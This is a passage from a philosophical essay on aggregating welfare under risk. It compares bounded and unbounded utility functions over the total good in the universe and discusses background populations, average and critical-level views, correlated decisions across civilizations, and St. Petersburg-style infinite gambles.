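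The exponential function doesn't avoid this argument. With a background of that kind, someone who uses it has an expected utility of minus infinity whichever option she takes, so the function can't rank her options. Someone with a bounded function such as x/(x+100) can still resist the argument, but she has to reject the idea that shifting all outcomes equally makes no difference. Wilkinson defends that idea by suggesting that differences in value are more fundamental than absolute levels, though he admits that others may disagree. In her view, the total amount of good determines how much a further difference matters.

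### Respecting what everyone prefers

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi argued for sums without mentioning backgrounds. Suppose that each person in a fixed population ranks gambles by expected utility, and that society, or an impartial observer, does too. Suppose also that society prefers one gamble to another whenever everyone does, and is indifferent between them whenever everyone is. Economists call this last condition ex ante Pareto, because it applies before anyone knows how a gamble turns out. Harsanyi proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

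In the proof, society's expected utility depends only on people's expected utilities, because society is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone is. If a fair coin decides between two prospects, each person's expected utility is the average of its values for the two, and so is society's. Other odds give weighted averages in the same way. A function that preserves all these averages has no curvature, so it is a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, plus a constant.

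This sum adds up what Cibinel calls decision-theoretic utilities, which need not be proportional to welfare. If people are cautious about their own welfare, each extra unit of welfare adds less to their utility. The sum includes these diminishing returns within each life, but it doesn't allow further diminishing returns across lives.

A bounded function of the total can therefore favor an option that everyone likes less. Suppose 100 people can each have 1 unit of welfare for certain, or they can all share a gamble with a 51% chance of 2 units each and otherwise nothing. Each person cares about her own expected welfare, which is 1.02 with the gamble, so everyone prefers the gamble. An observer with the utility function x/(x+10), where x is total welfare, prefers the certain option. The table includes a third option, in which each person gets a separate gamble at the same odds.

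| | Expected welfare per person | Observer's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit each for certain | 1.00 | 0.909 |
| One shared toss | 1.02 | 0.486 |
| A separate toss for each person | 1.02 | 0.910 |

She refuses the shared toss, against the wishes of all 100 people, but accepts the separate ones. Each person faces the same gamble either way. But the separate tosses nearly always average out, leaving the total close to 102, while the shared toss leaves everyone with nothing 49% of the time.

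The observer can say that losing everyone at once is worse than the sum of the losses to each person, and many people do feel this way. But in this example only the 100 people's welfare is at stake, and each of them would accept the risk, so the observer has to explain for whom the shared toss is worse. The exponential function passes the test of ignoring a known background, but it too fails the test of unanimity, because with s = 10 the sure option is worth nearly 1 and the shared toss 0.51.

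Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows that the conflict is general. If the goodness of outcomes is additive and utility is bounded, the theory recommends some prospects that are better for no one and worse for some people. In the abstract of a talk, Kosonen explains that this is awkward because there are strong arguments both for adding up welfare and for maximizing expected utility. Since total welfare may be arbitrarily large, anyone who accepts both along with a bound on utility needs a non-linear function from welfare to utility, and that function causes the theory to recommend such prospects.

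The observer could bound the value of each life separately and never have to overrule the 100 people. But if the number of people is unlimited, the total is too, just as it is with a separate bound for each region.

Even if unanimity is only roughly right, a social utility function that nearly respects it must stay close to a weighted sum. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that a function within a fixed margin of satisfying the Pareto conditions differs from some weighted sum by at most half that margin. For x/(x+10), even the best-fitting straight line over totals from 0 to 200 is off by up to about 0.31. The margin would therefore have to be at least 0.61, which is too large to count as nearly respecting unanimity when the function rises by only 0.95 over the whole range.

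Letting society depart from expected utility theory doesn't help much either. Welfare levels can be put in a table, with a row for each possible state of the world and a column for each person. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, require society to prefer an option that is better in every row, and also one that is better in every column. They derive a sum over both states and people from these requirements and a few other axioms, so society maximizes expected utility even though they don't assume that it does. Cibinel reports a similar result. The observer with the bounded function satisfies only the row requirement.

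A more promising objection is to the unanimity principle itself. Mongin (2017) argues that the principle is too broad because it covers people who agree on an option for incompatible reasons, which he calls spurious unanimity. Suppose half of a town would profit from a dam only if the next decade is wet, and the other half only if it is dry. If each half is 90% sure of the weather it needs, the whole town may vote for the dam, although half of them will almost certainly be disappointed. Their agreement gives an observer little reason to build it. But the 100 people with the shared toss agree about the odds and what they stand to gain, so Mongin's objection does not justify an observer in overruling them.

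Whether she sides with these 100 people also depends on how well strangers are doing in places the gamble can't affect. Once there are more than 4,890 units of welfare elsewhere, her function is flat enough around the new total that she accepts the shared toss.

### The ancient Egyptians

Philosophers first raised this kind of complaint against average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average welfare. Jeff McMahan made the objection in 1981, and Derek Parfit gave it its usual form in 1984. Parfit argued that whether it is good to have a child should not depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Under average utilitarianism it does, because the Egyptians' welfare affects whether a child with a fairly good life would raise or lower the average.

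In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, the average view's verdict depends on people whom neither option affects. Ten billion people have a welfare of 1. One option raises them all to 2, and the other creates new people with a welfare of 1.5. The average view favours the first option, however many new people there would be. But suppose historians find that a trillion people with a welfare of 0 once lived. The first option now gives an average of about 0.02, while creating a hundred billion new people gives about 0.14, so the average view favours the second option.

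In *Separability of People*, Broome rejects average utilitarianism because it conflicts with separability. He also rejects the view that the value of adding a person might depend on how many people already exist. A universe-wide goal with diminishing returns conflicts with his rejection of that view if utility measures how good an outcome is. If utility measures only an agent's attitude to risk, the conflict arises only for gambles.

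With a bounded function of the total, more good is always better. A discovery about Egypt can change her choice between gambles, but not her ranking of outcomes that are certain. Suppose u = x/(x+100) and she faces the earlier choice between 100 units for certain and a 60% chance of 200.

| Good that already exists | Sure gain of 100 | 60% chance of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 300 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
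| 10,000 | 0.99020 | 0.99021 |

With no background units, she takes the sure gain. With 300 she is indifferent, and with 10,000 she gambles. If those units were good lives in ancient Egypt, she would need to know how many there were before choosing which project to fund. Wilkinson (2020) raises a similar objection in *In Defense of Fanaticism*. He argues that anyone who refuses to prefer tiny chances of vast goods to modest certainties must let their rankings depend on remote events that their choices do not affect.

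She can reasonably reply that losing the gamble leaves the universe empty if nothing else exists, but almost as good as before if 10,000 units exist elsewhere, so caution makes more sense in the first case. Someone in charge of the only inhabited planet should arguably take fewer risks with it than someone in charge of one among thousands. However, this intuition seems to concern whether anyone will be left, so it fits living and future people better than dead ones. But her function counts a good life on the Nile four thousand years ago exactly as it counts one on another planet today.

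Some values also reasonably depend on the rest of the world. How much it matters to preserve a language may depend on whether other people still speak it, even far away. Anyone who values variety will want to know what already exists. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) makes a similar concession about equality. If inequality is bad between members of the same community, the welfare of a child's future neighbours may bear on whether to have the child. The paper sees nothing absurd in that, because the neighbours stand in a significant relation to the child and the Egyptians do not.

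It is hard to design a goal that takes account of people nearby but ignores remote people such as the ancient Egyptians. Tarsney and colleagues examine a proposal by Kalle Grill to average welfare within each generation and then add up the averages. The welfare of ancient Egyptians then doesn't affect decisions about having children today, but it still affects whether a woman in ancient Mesoamerica should have a child, although she could never have heard of them. The welfare of people in distant galaxies also matters if they are born in the same period.

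Worse, a change that harms everyone can increase this sum. Suppose two people with welfare 21 and 31 are born in the first period, and one person with welfare 11 in the second. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If the person with welfare 21 is instead born in the second period and everyone's welfare is 1 lower, the first period has one person at 30 and the second has two at 10 and 20. The averages are then 30 and 15, which add up to 45. So a goal that is a sum can still go badly wrong if it adds up periods or places and counts the people in them only through an average.

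Other ways of grouping people won't make the idea work. Significant relations tend to form chains, in which each person is connected to the next but the first has no connection to the last. Tarsney and colleagues point out that such relations can't divide humanity into separate groups, each with its own average.

The best reply for someone with diminishing returns in the total may be that Egypt hardly ever makes a practical difference. Suppose u = x/(x+100) and the background contains b units. To give up a sure 100 units for a gamble that yields either 200 or nothing, she needs a chance of winning of at least ½ + 50/(b + 200). That is 75% with no background and 50.5% with 10,000 units. If the Egyptologists are wrong by 1,000 units in either direction, the second figure changes by only about 0.05 percentage points. Tarsney and Thomas prove that many other non-additive views also come to agree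 with additive ones as the background grows. The exact amount of good in the past would matter only if her choice involved about as much good as everything else that exists.

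## Working out how diminishing returns over the universe behave locally

Someone whose utility is x/(x+100), where x is the total good in the universe, has bounded utility. But if 10,000 units of good already exist elsewhere, she treats gambles over another 100 or 200 units almost as if her utility were linear. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that anyone with a bounded goal about the whole universe is normally in this situation. On leading cosmological theories, the observable universe is a tiny part of the whole, so there are very likely vast numbers of civilizations elsewhere, and humanity can change the total amount of good only slightly. A smooth curve is close to a straight line over a short enough stretch, so they conclude that someone with such a goal may as well treat value as linear in whatever humanity can affect.

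This matters because people often adopt a bound to avoid certain gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happily and freely in our solar system. They compare a guarantee of this utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of producing a near-best future across billions of galaxies and otherwise ends in extinction. With linear utility, the gamble is vastly better. That seems absurd to many people, and a bound seems to avoid it.

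Suppose her utility is u = x/(x+1), where x is the total value in the universe and one such utopia counts as 1 unit. If nothing else exists, the utopia gives a utility of 0.5 and the best future gives almost 1, so she would need about a 50% chance of the best future before giving up the utopia. If a thousand equally good societies exist elsewhere, the utopia adds about a millionth to her utility and the best future adds about a thousandth, so a 0.1% chance is enough. With more than about 100,000 such societies elsewhere, she accepts the 0.001% gamble that she adopted the bound to avoid.

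### How small the change has to be

Let B be the amount of good in the background and x the amount that her choice adds. A Taylor expansion approximates a smooth function near a given point:

u(B + x) ≈ u(B) + u′(B)x + ½u″(B)x²

Here u′(B) is the slope of u at B, the utility that one more unit adds, and u″(B) is the rate at which the slope changes, which is negative if she has diminishing returns. The term u(B) is the same for every option, so it can't affect her choice. The middle term is linear in x, so only the last term makes her cautious. Its size relative to the middle term is x/2 multiplied by −u″(B)/u′(B).

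The statistician John Pratt proposed −u″/u′ as a measure of risk aversion in 1964. Its inverse, −u′/u″, is called risk tolerance and comes in the same units as the good itself, such as lives or galaxies. Her utility is therefore nearly linear in x if x is small compared with her risk tolerance at B. For the four sample functions, the risk tolerance is:

| Utility function | Risk tolerance at background B |
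|---|---|
| x | infinite |
| log(1+x) | B + 1 |
| x/(x+k) | (B + k)/2 |
| 1−exp(−x/s) | s |

The Taylor expansion only describes the function near B. But if risk aversion doesn't rise between B and B + x, the last unit in that whole range is worth at least exp(−x/T) times as much as the first, where T is the risk tolerance at B. When x is a hundredth of T, for example, the last unit is worth at least 99% as much.

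The guarantee fails for functions with a corner. Suppose value rises in a straight line up to some total and then stays flat. Just below that total the function has no curvature, so her risk tolerance there is infinite, yet the next few units may be worth nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore state their claim for differentiable functions, which have no corners.

### Twenty billion galaxies

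Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could still affect 20 billion galaxies. Suppose utility is u = x/(x+10⁹), where x is the number of galaxies full of good lives, so that a billion full galaxies are halfway to the bound. The table compares filling half of the 20 billion with filling all of them.

| Full galaxies elsewhere | Risk tolerance, in galaxies | Value of filling half, as a share of filling all |
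|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10⁸ | 95.5% |
| 10¹⁰ | 5.5 × 10⁹ | 73.8% |
| 10¹¹ | 5.1 × 10¹⁰ | 54.5% |
| 10¹² | 5.0 × 10¹¹ | 50.5% |
| 10¹⁵ | 5.0 × 10¹⁴ | 50.0005% |

The last column also gives the chance of success at which she would be indifferent between filling half the galaxies for certain and a gamble that fills either all of them or none. She is very cautious with no background, but with 10¹⁵ full galaxies elsewhere, she takes almost any gamble that offers more full galaxies on average.

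If the function is instead 1−exp(−x/10⁹), filling half the galaxies is worth 99.995% as much as filling all of them, whatever the background. A known background multiplies every gain by the same factor, as the algebra for separability showed, so it can't change the ratio between two gains. Her risk tolerance stays at a billion galaxies, one-twentieth of humanity's 20 billion.

So humanity's tiny share of the universe doesn't guarantee that the curve is nearly straight over the range humanity can affect. With a background of 10¹⁵ full galaxies, humanity can raise the total by only 0.002%, yet the exponential function is as sharply curved over that range as it would be in an empty universe. Any smooth function is nearly straight close to a fixed point, but a larger background moves the point along the curve without reducing the amount humanity can add. Diminishing returns don't guarantee that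 the curve straightens as the point moves.

The argument therefore needs a further premise. This could be that risk aversion falls towards zero as the background grows, as it does with x/(x+k) and the unbounded logarithm, or that she sets the bound at a cosmic scale from the start. If s is 10¹³ galaxies instead of 10⁹, the exponential function makes half the galaxies worth 50.025% as much as all of them.

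Falling risk aversion seems the more natural assumption for someone whose concern is the whole universe. If she has the exponential function with s = 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ galaxies are already full, she prefers filling one billion more for certain to a 60% chance of filling all 20 billion, although neither outcome would noticeably change the total. A desire to avoid a bad universe can hardly explain this preference. When the background is known, she chooses exactly as she would if she applied the same function to the difference she makes.

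But the exponential is the only smooth bounded function that lets her ignore a known background, so she can't simply dismiss it. If she wants astronomy to be irrelevant to her choices, she has to be equally cautious about a billion galaxies no matter how many others exist.

A large background also reduces how much is at stake for her. If her utility is x/(x+10⁹), filling all 20 billion galaxies adds 0.95 to it in an otherwise empty universe, but about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ when 10¹⁵ galaxies are full elsewhere. This makes no difference if she cares only about the universe-wide goal, because the value of every option shrinks by the same or nearly the same factor. It could matter a great deal if she also has other aims.

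### Averages with a large background

Carl Shulman made much the same argument eleven years earlier on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2014), and applied it to average views too. Suppose p people live out of reach, and we add n people whose welfare is higher than theirs by w on average. The average then rises by wn/(n+p), so doubling n nearly doubles the gain when n is small compared with p, but adds almost nothing when n is much larger than p.

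For example, let a generation be ten billion people and let p be a hundred billion, roughly the number of humans who have ever lived. One further generation raises the average by 0.09w, ten raise it by 0.5w and a hundred raise it by 0.91w, so a hundred generations are worth only ten times as much as one. But if we also count 10¹⁷ past animals, a hundred generations are worth almost exactly a hundred times as much as one.

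Shulman uses this to reply to a thought experiment by Nick Beckstead. World leaders decide to build a system to deflect asteroids, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that an enormous population lived wonderful lives long ago in another region of spacetime, and the leaders conclude that the system matters much less than they thought. Beckstead finds this conclusion unreasonable and takes it as evidence against diminishing returns. Shulman points out that the same discovery makes these views nearly linear over the populations that Earth could support. The discovery therefore lowers the value of helping the present generation by at least as large a factor as it lowers the value of saving future generations, and the long future becomes more important relative to the present.

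He grants that the argument does not apply to some forms of diminishing returns, such as a view on which value stops at twenty years of healthy life, or one on which each successive person adds half as much as the one before. The second view is the exponential function again in discrete steps. But people who believe in diminishing returns rarely have anything so steep in mind. They would normally agree that adding a thousand people to seven billion is worth about a thousand times as much as adding one.

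Tarsney and Thomas formalized the observation about averages by proving that average utilitarianism comes to agree with critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up each person's welfare minus a fixed critical level c. On a critical-level view, adding someone whose welfare is below c makes the world worse, even if her life is good for her.

The derivation takes only a few steps. Let the background Z contain |Z| people with average welfare c, and let an option X contain |X| people with average welfare a. The average for everyone together is

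(a|X| + c|Z|) / (|X| + |Z|)

Subtracting c, which is the same for every option, leaves

(a − c)|X| / (|X| + |Z|)

The numerator is the critical-level value of X, with the background average as the critical level. The denominator also depends on the option, because options may contain different numbers of people. But if |Z| is large enough, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so the numerator determines the ranking.

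Their example shows how quickly this happens. It is a choice between raising ten billion people from a welfare of 1 to 2 and adding n people at 1.5. Suppose the background has an average welfare of 0.

| People in the background | New people needed for the second option to win |
|---|---|
| None | No number is enough |
| 10 billion | 20 billion |
| 100 billion | 7.6 billion |
| 10 trillion | 6.68 billion |
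| Limit as the background grows | 6.67 billion |

The limit is the number total utilitarianism requires, because critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of 0 is the same as total utilitarianism. A background of 3.4 billion people, about a third of the number alive in the example, is enough for the second option to rank higher if n is sufficiently large.

The welfare of the background population matters as well as its size. If a very large background has an average welfare of 1, the second option needs 20 billion new people to be better. If the average is 1.5 or more, no number of new people is enough, and above 1.5 adding them makes things worse. So the convergence removes the insensitivity to numbers that distinguishes average utilitarianism from additive views, but which lives are worth adding still depends on the welfare of distant populations.

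Tarsney and Thomas also prove that the sizes of the differences in value converge, not only the ranking. For gambles with finitely many outcomes, the average view and the critical-level view therefore agree about which gamble has the higher expected value if a large enough background is certain to exist.

### Variable-value and egalitarian views

Some philosophers think that adding people makes the world better, but by less and less. Thomas Hurka's variable-value views multiply a population's average welfare by a number that rises with the population's size and levels off. For small populations, these views resemble total utilitarianism. When the background population is huge, the number is close to its ceiling under every option, so the options differ in value almost entirely because of average welfare. Tarsney and Thomas show that these views then converge on the same critical-level view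 as average utilitarianism. How large the background population must be depends on how slowly the number levels off, so there is no general threshold.

Views that penalize inequality converge on the priority view. One such view takes total welfare and subtracts a constant α times the number of people times the average difference in welfare between two people. Raising one person's welfare by one unit widens the gap between her and everyone worse off and narrows the gap between her and everyone better off. With α = ¼, the gain therefore counts as 1.5 units if she is worse off than everyone else, 1 if she is in the middle and 0.5 if she is better off than everyone else.

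In a small population, helping several people at once can change who is better off than whom, so the weight on each of them depends on what happens to the others. When the background population is large, nothing we do changes the overall distribution of welfare much, so each person's weight depends only on where her own welfare falls within it, and the total is a sum over people.

The convergence does not give a sum of ordinary numbers for one well-known view, geometric rank-discounting. This view orders people from worst off to best off and gives each a fixed fraction β of the weight of the person before. Suppose 86 people in the background have a welfare of 100, and β is 0.9. Adding two people at 99 is then better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000, because the person at 1,000 comes after everyone in the background and so gets almost no weight. The same result holds for any number in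 place of 1,000 if the background is large enough.

This exception arises for the same reason as the exponential one. In both cases each step counts for a fixed fraction of the previous step, so the steps never become nearly equal, however long the series is. If the weights instead level off at some positive number, the view converges on total utilitarianism, as long as nobody we add is worse off than the worst-off person in the background.

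### How much there is elsewhere

Whether this matters in practice depends on the size of the real background population. Tarsney and Thomas first estimate how many animals have lived on Earth. They assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals are alive at any time and that a tenth of them die each year, which implies that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. By comparison, fewer than 10¹⁰ humans are alive today.

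A mouse should arguably count for less than a human. If every mammal in the background counts as a fiftieth of a human, the figure falls to about 10¹⁶. Weighting animals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons lowers it to about 10¹³, still a thousand times the present human population.

The future could be larger than any of these. If ten billion people live at a time, each for a century, until Earth becomes uninhabitable in about a billion years, 10¹⁷ people will live in that time. Nick Bostrom estimates about 10⁵² lives for a civilization that settles space and runs digital minds. Only life elsewhere could provide a larger background. Tarsney and Thomas calculate that the universe is at least 154 times as large as the part we could ever reach, so if life arises independently in many places, at least 99% of it should be out of reach. They call this hypothesis entirely speculative and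 put much less confidence in it than in the count of mammals.

To see what the estimates imply, they ask how much present welfare average utilitarians should give up to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent the future population from existing. In their example, 10¹⁰ people now have an average welfare of 1, the 10¹⁷ future people would have 2, the background has an average of 0, and the chance of catastrophe is 50%. To cut that chance by one in a billion, each person now should be willing to give up:

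| People in the background | Welfare worth giving up per person |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000000002 |
| 10¹³ | 0.000004 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.02 |
| Any number, on the critical-level view | 0.02 |

In the second row, the background is much larger than the present generation but much smaller than the future one. A future population ten times larger would hardly change the result, but a background ten times larger would raise it almost tenfold. The average view fully matches the critical-level view only in the third row, where the background is much larger than the future.

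These figures support the case for averages better than the case for a bounded function of the total. An average depends on the number of individuals in the background, even if their lives are neutral, while a function such as x/(x+k) depends on the amount of good. Tarsney and Thomas think the average welfare of past animals is probably close to zero and may well be negative, since most wild animals die young. If it is exactly zero, 10²⁰ animals add nothing to the total, and x/(x+k) curves as sharply as if they had never lived. The same is true if happiness and misery in alien civilizations cancel out.

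The size of the universe also proves little by itself. If the universe were 154 times the size of the reachable part, about three trillion galaxies would be out of reach. If they are all full of good lives, then with k = 10⁹, filling half of humanity's galaxies is worth 50.2% as much as filling all of them. If only one in a thousand is full, the figure is 86%. So for a universe-wide bound at this scale, Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion holds only if flourishing civilizations are fairly common.

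Defenders of average views could try to shrink the background by counting only people in the agent's causal future. Tarsney and Thomas show that agents who do this may hinder each other. Suppose Ann lives before Ben, and both maximize average welfare in their own future. Ann can create a person with welfare 0, who will die before Ben chooses, or one with welfare −1, who will still be alive afterwards. Ben can then create three people with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6.

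If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that person and picks the single life at 6, for an average of 3 in Ann's future. If she creates the person at −1, Ben picks the three lives at 5 to dilute the misery, for an average of 3.5 in Ann's future. So she creates the person at −1. But both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which gives an average of 3.75 in Ann's future and 5 in Ben's.

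Including the whole background also has a drawback, since other people can manipulate it. In another of their examples, average utilitarians live in the Milky Way and total utilitarians live in the Andromeda galaxy. The Andromedans create an astronomical number of small creatures with bland lives and send proof of it. The average welfare of the background is now close to zero, so the average utilitarians must act like total utilitarians, as the Andromedans wanted. Someone whose utility is a bounded function of total welfare isn't vulnerable to this trick, because bland lives add nothing to the total. To make her utility more linear, the Andromedans would have to produce a great deal of real good, which she would welcome.

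### When distant agents decide alike

So far we have assumed that the background is the same whatever she chooses, but this is doubtful if many agents elsewhere reason as she does. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, adapts a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who cannot communicate each choose whether to take $5 for themselves or give $2 to every other player. A player is better off taking the $5 whatever the others do, but each player gets $38 if everyone gives and only $5 if everyone takes.

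Now suppose the players know they think very much alike. If one of them decides to give, she should expect most of the others to give too. Evidential decision theorists, who judge an act by what they would expect if they performed it, conclude that she should give. Causal decision theorists, who count only what an act brings about, reply that her choice has no effect on the others, so she should take the $5. The dispute is unresolved, but Oesterheld argues that it matters well beyond such games, because a large enough universe probably contains many agents who think about these problems as we do. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists later work on the idea under the name "evidential cooperation in large worlds".

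If she accepts the evidential view, the relevant change is no longer what her own civilization can do. It is what all the civilizations that decide alike can do together. Suppose each of them can fill 20 billion galaxies, and 10¹⁵ galaxies are full whatever they decide. With u = x/(x+10⁹), the comparison between filling half and filling all becomes:

| Civilizations that decide alike | Value of all filling half, as a share of all filling all |
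|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0005% |
| 1,000 | 50.5% |
| 100,000 | 75% |
| 10 million | 99.5% |

The condition for linearity is the same as before, except that x now stands for the joint change. Her risk tolerance at this background is 5 × 10¹⁴ galaxies, but 100,000 civilizations can together fill 2 × 10¹⁵, so diminishing returns matter again even though each civilization still controls a minute share of the total.

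But correlated decisions restore her caution only when the risks are correlated too. Suppose each of the 100,000 civilizations can fill 10 billion galaxies for certain or take a 55% chance of filling 20 billion. If the outcomes are independent, about 55% of the gambles succeed, and together the civilizations almost certainly fill more galaxies by gambling. She should therefore gamble, just as she would with linear utility. But if the gamble depends on a disputed physical theory that is either true everywhere or false everywhere, the civilizations all succeed or all fail, and she should gamble only if the chance of success is at least 75%.

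They also affect how she weighs the universe against her other aims. Shulman imagines people who decide not to invest in their planet's future because it is "a mote in a vast universe" and can barely change average welfare. If people throughout the universe reason this way, they might together reduce its value by 10%. This is a commons problem, like overfishing, in which negligible individual contributions add up to a significant loss. Someone who takes correlated decisions into account has a reason to invest anyway, although she can't cause anyone else to do the same.

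Oesterheld is mainly interested in agents who make decisions in the same way but have different values. Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. She can reduce it a little further, for a gain of 1 by her own standards, or do something worth 100 to people elsewhere who care about art and science. One of those people may face the reverse choice in a world full of art and misery. If their decisions are correlated, each does better by her own standards when they help each other. Returns diminish here because further improvements within one world become harder to find, which would happen even if both agents valued the total across the universe linearly.

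The size of the joint change depends on who makes up the background. The 10¹⁷ or more mammals in Earth's past never considered how to divide resources between the present and the future, and wild animals on other planets don't either. As Shulman notes, if technological civilizations are extremely rare compared with other life that matters morally, almost all the welfare in the universe is independent of what agents like us decide. The background then stays fixed, and the joint change may be small enough for near-linearity to hold. If most of the good elsewhere instead belongs to civilizations that reason as we do, it largely depends on the same decision and can't be treated as background.

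## Testing an unbounded function on infinite gambles

Every gamble so far has had finitely many possible outcomes, and an unbounded utility function works as well as a bounded one for those. Gambles with infinitely many outcomes are harder to handle, and they arise easily. A coin can take any number of tosses to land heads, and someone who wonders how many inhabited galaxies exist may be unable to name a largest possible number.

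We can test a utility function by looking for a gamble whose expected utility is infinite or undefined. If the function is unbounded, and we allow any list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to one, such a gamble always exists.

### The St. Petersburg game

Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the world gains 2ⁿ units of good: 2 for heads on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. The chance of taking exactly n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible number of tosses adds 1/2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected gain. The total is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite.

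Someone with linear utility should then give up any guaranteed amount of good for a single play, although the game has a 75% chance of yielding 4 units or less. Daniel Bernoulli published the puzzle in 1738, with prizes in money, in the proceedings of the St. Petersburg Academy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* cites Ian Hacking's estimate that few of us would pay even $25 to play. The recommendation looks absurd, but the same entry points out that it is not yet strictly a paradox, because nobody has derived a contradiction.

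Bernoulli replied that money has diminishing returns and proposed a logarithmic utility function. With log(1+x), the game has an expected utility of about 1.66, the same as receiving about 4.3 units for certain.

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that logarithmic utility solves only the original St. Petersburg game. If the prizes grow fast enough, the logarithm gives an infinite expectation too. The same problem arises for any utility function without an upper bound, because the prize with probability 1/2ⁿ can be chosen to have a utility of at least 2ⁿ for each n. If the function has no lower bound, losses chosen in the same way give an expected utility of negative infinity.

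| Utility function | Change in good if heads first comes on toss 1, 2, 3, 4 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2, 4, 8, 16 | +∞ |
| log(1+x) | 6.4, 53.6, 2,980, 8.9 million | +∞ |
| 1−exp(−x/100) | −110, −161, −220, −283 | −∞ |
| x/(x+100), for x ≥ 0 | no sequence works | always between 0 and 1 |

So diminishing returns are not enough to pass the test. The third row matters to anyone who chose the exponential function because it let them ignore a known background. The function's upper bound doesn't protect against losses, and the function fails the test with losses that grow by only about 69 units a round.

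Infinite expected utilities are also of little use for comparing options. As Goodsell points out in *Unbounded Utility* (2023), adding one unit to every prize clearly improves the St. Petersburg game, but the expected utility is infinite either way. A one-in-a-million chance of playing also has infinite expected utility, so by this measure it is as good as playing for certain.

### Sums that depend on their order

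If a goal counts both good and bad, an expectation can fail to exist at all. In 2004 the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek described what they called the Pasadena game. Again someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the payoff has size 2ⁿ/n, and it is a gain when n is odd and a loss when n is even. The first few payoffs are 2, −2, 2.67 and −4. Multiplying each by its probability gives

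1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

In this order, the running total approaches 0.69. If we add the same terms in a repeating pattern of one gain and then two losses, the total approaches 0.35. With two gains and then one loss, it approaches 1.04. Other orders can make the total approach any number we choose, or go to positive or negative infinity.

A prospect is only a set of outcomes with a probability for each, so it doesn't determine an order for adding the terms. If she adds them in the order of the tosses, her valuation depends on the device that generates the gamble, not just on the outcomes and their probabilities. A spinning pointer could produce the same payoffs with the same probabilities, and then no payoff would come first.

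### A contradiction without utilities

A short proof from three assumptions shows that her preferences themselves are at fault. This rebuts a reply she could make, that these examples only discredit expected utility as a way of calculating.

- Antisymmetry: she never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- Unbounded utilities: there is an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before. This means that she prefers a 50% chance of the next outcome, and otherwise some fixed baseline, to the current outcome for certain.
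- Dominance: suppose a random device selects one of a list of gambles, and the list may be infinite. If someone replaces every gamble on the list with one that she prefers, she prefers the new arrangement to the old one.

Someone with linear utility satisfies the second assumption with the baseline 0 and the outcomes 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. She also prefers a 50% chance of 1 to getting 0 for sure. The first two columns below describe a prospect, and the third shows the even gamble that replaces each outcome.

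| Outcome | Chance | Preferred replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 or 3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 or 9 |
| 9 | 1/16 | 0 or 27 |
| … | … | … |

By dominance, she prefers the new prospect. But it gives every outcome the same chance as the original prospect did. The outcome 1 comes only from the first row, so its chance is half of 1/2, or 1/4. The outcome 3 comes only from the second row, with a chance of 1/8, and 9 has a chance of 1/16. Every row also yields 0 half the time, so the total chance of 0 is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, or 1/2. She therefore prefers the prospect to itself, which antisymmetry rules out.

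The amounts of good only illustrate the second assumption. For logarithmic utility, a suitable sequence of outcomes starts with 1, 4, 25 and 676. The proof uses only her preferences between gambles. It doesn't assume that a utility function exists, that her preferences are transitive or that she can compare every pair of prospects.

This is why it doesn't help to give the St. Petersburg game a hyperreal value. The hyperreal numbers add infinite and infinitely small quantities to the ordinary numbers, but if her preferences contain a contradiction, no number system can represent them. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) gives another reason why the game has no such value. Any number in a system like this is either no greater than some finite number or greater than every finite number. A sure payoff of the first kind is worse than the game, and one of the second kind is better, because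 the game always ends with a finite prize. So no sure payoff is exactly as good as playing.

The proof does not apply to a bounded function, because utility cannot double forever. If x units of good have a utility of x/(x+100), one unit has a utility of about 0.01, which can more than double at most six times without exceeding 1.

### Good and bad outcomes together

If outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, a principle weaker than dominance still leads to a contradiction: if every gamble on the list is better than one fixed outcome, so is the whole arrangement, and likewise for worse. Rejecting dominance is therefore not enough, though it is the obvious assumption to attack because it compares infinitely many pairs of gambles.

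Suppose she has linear utility and faces a gamble with possible totals of +1, −3, +9, −27, +81 and so on, with respective probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. We can first group the outcomes in pairs. The +1 and the −3 together contribute 1/2 − 3/4, or −0.25. The +9 and the −27 contribute about −0.56, and every later pair is also negative. Whichever pair comes up, she faces a gamble worse than 0, so the whole prospect is worse than 0.

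We can also leave the +1 unpaired and pair the rest. The +1 alone is better than 0. The −3 and the +9 together contribute 0.375, the −27 and the +81 contribute about 0.84, and every later pair is also positive. By the same principle, the whole prospect is better than 0.

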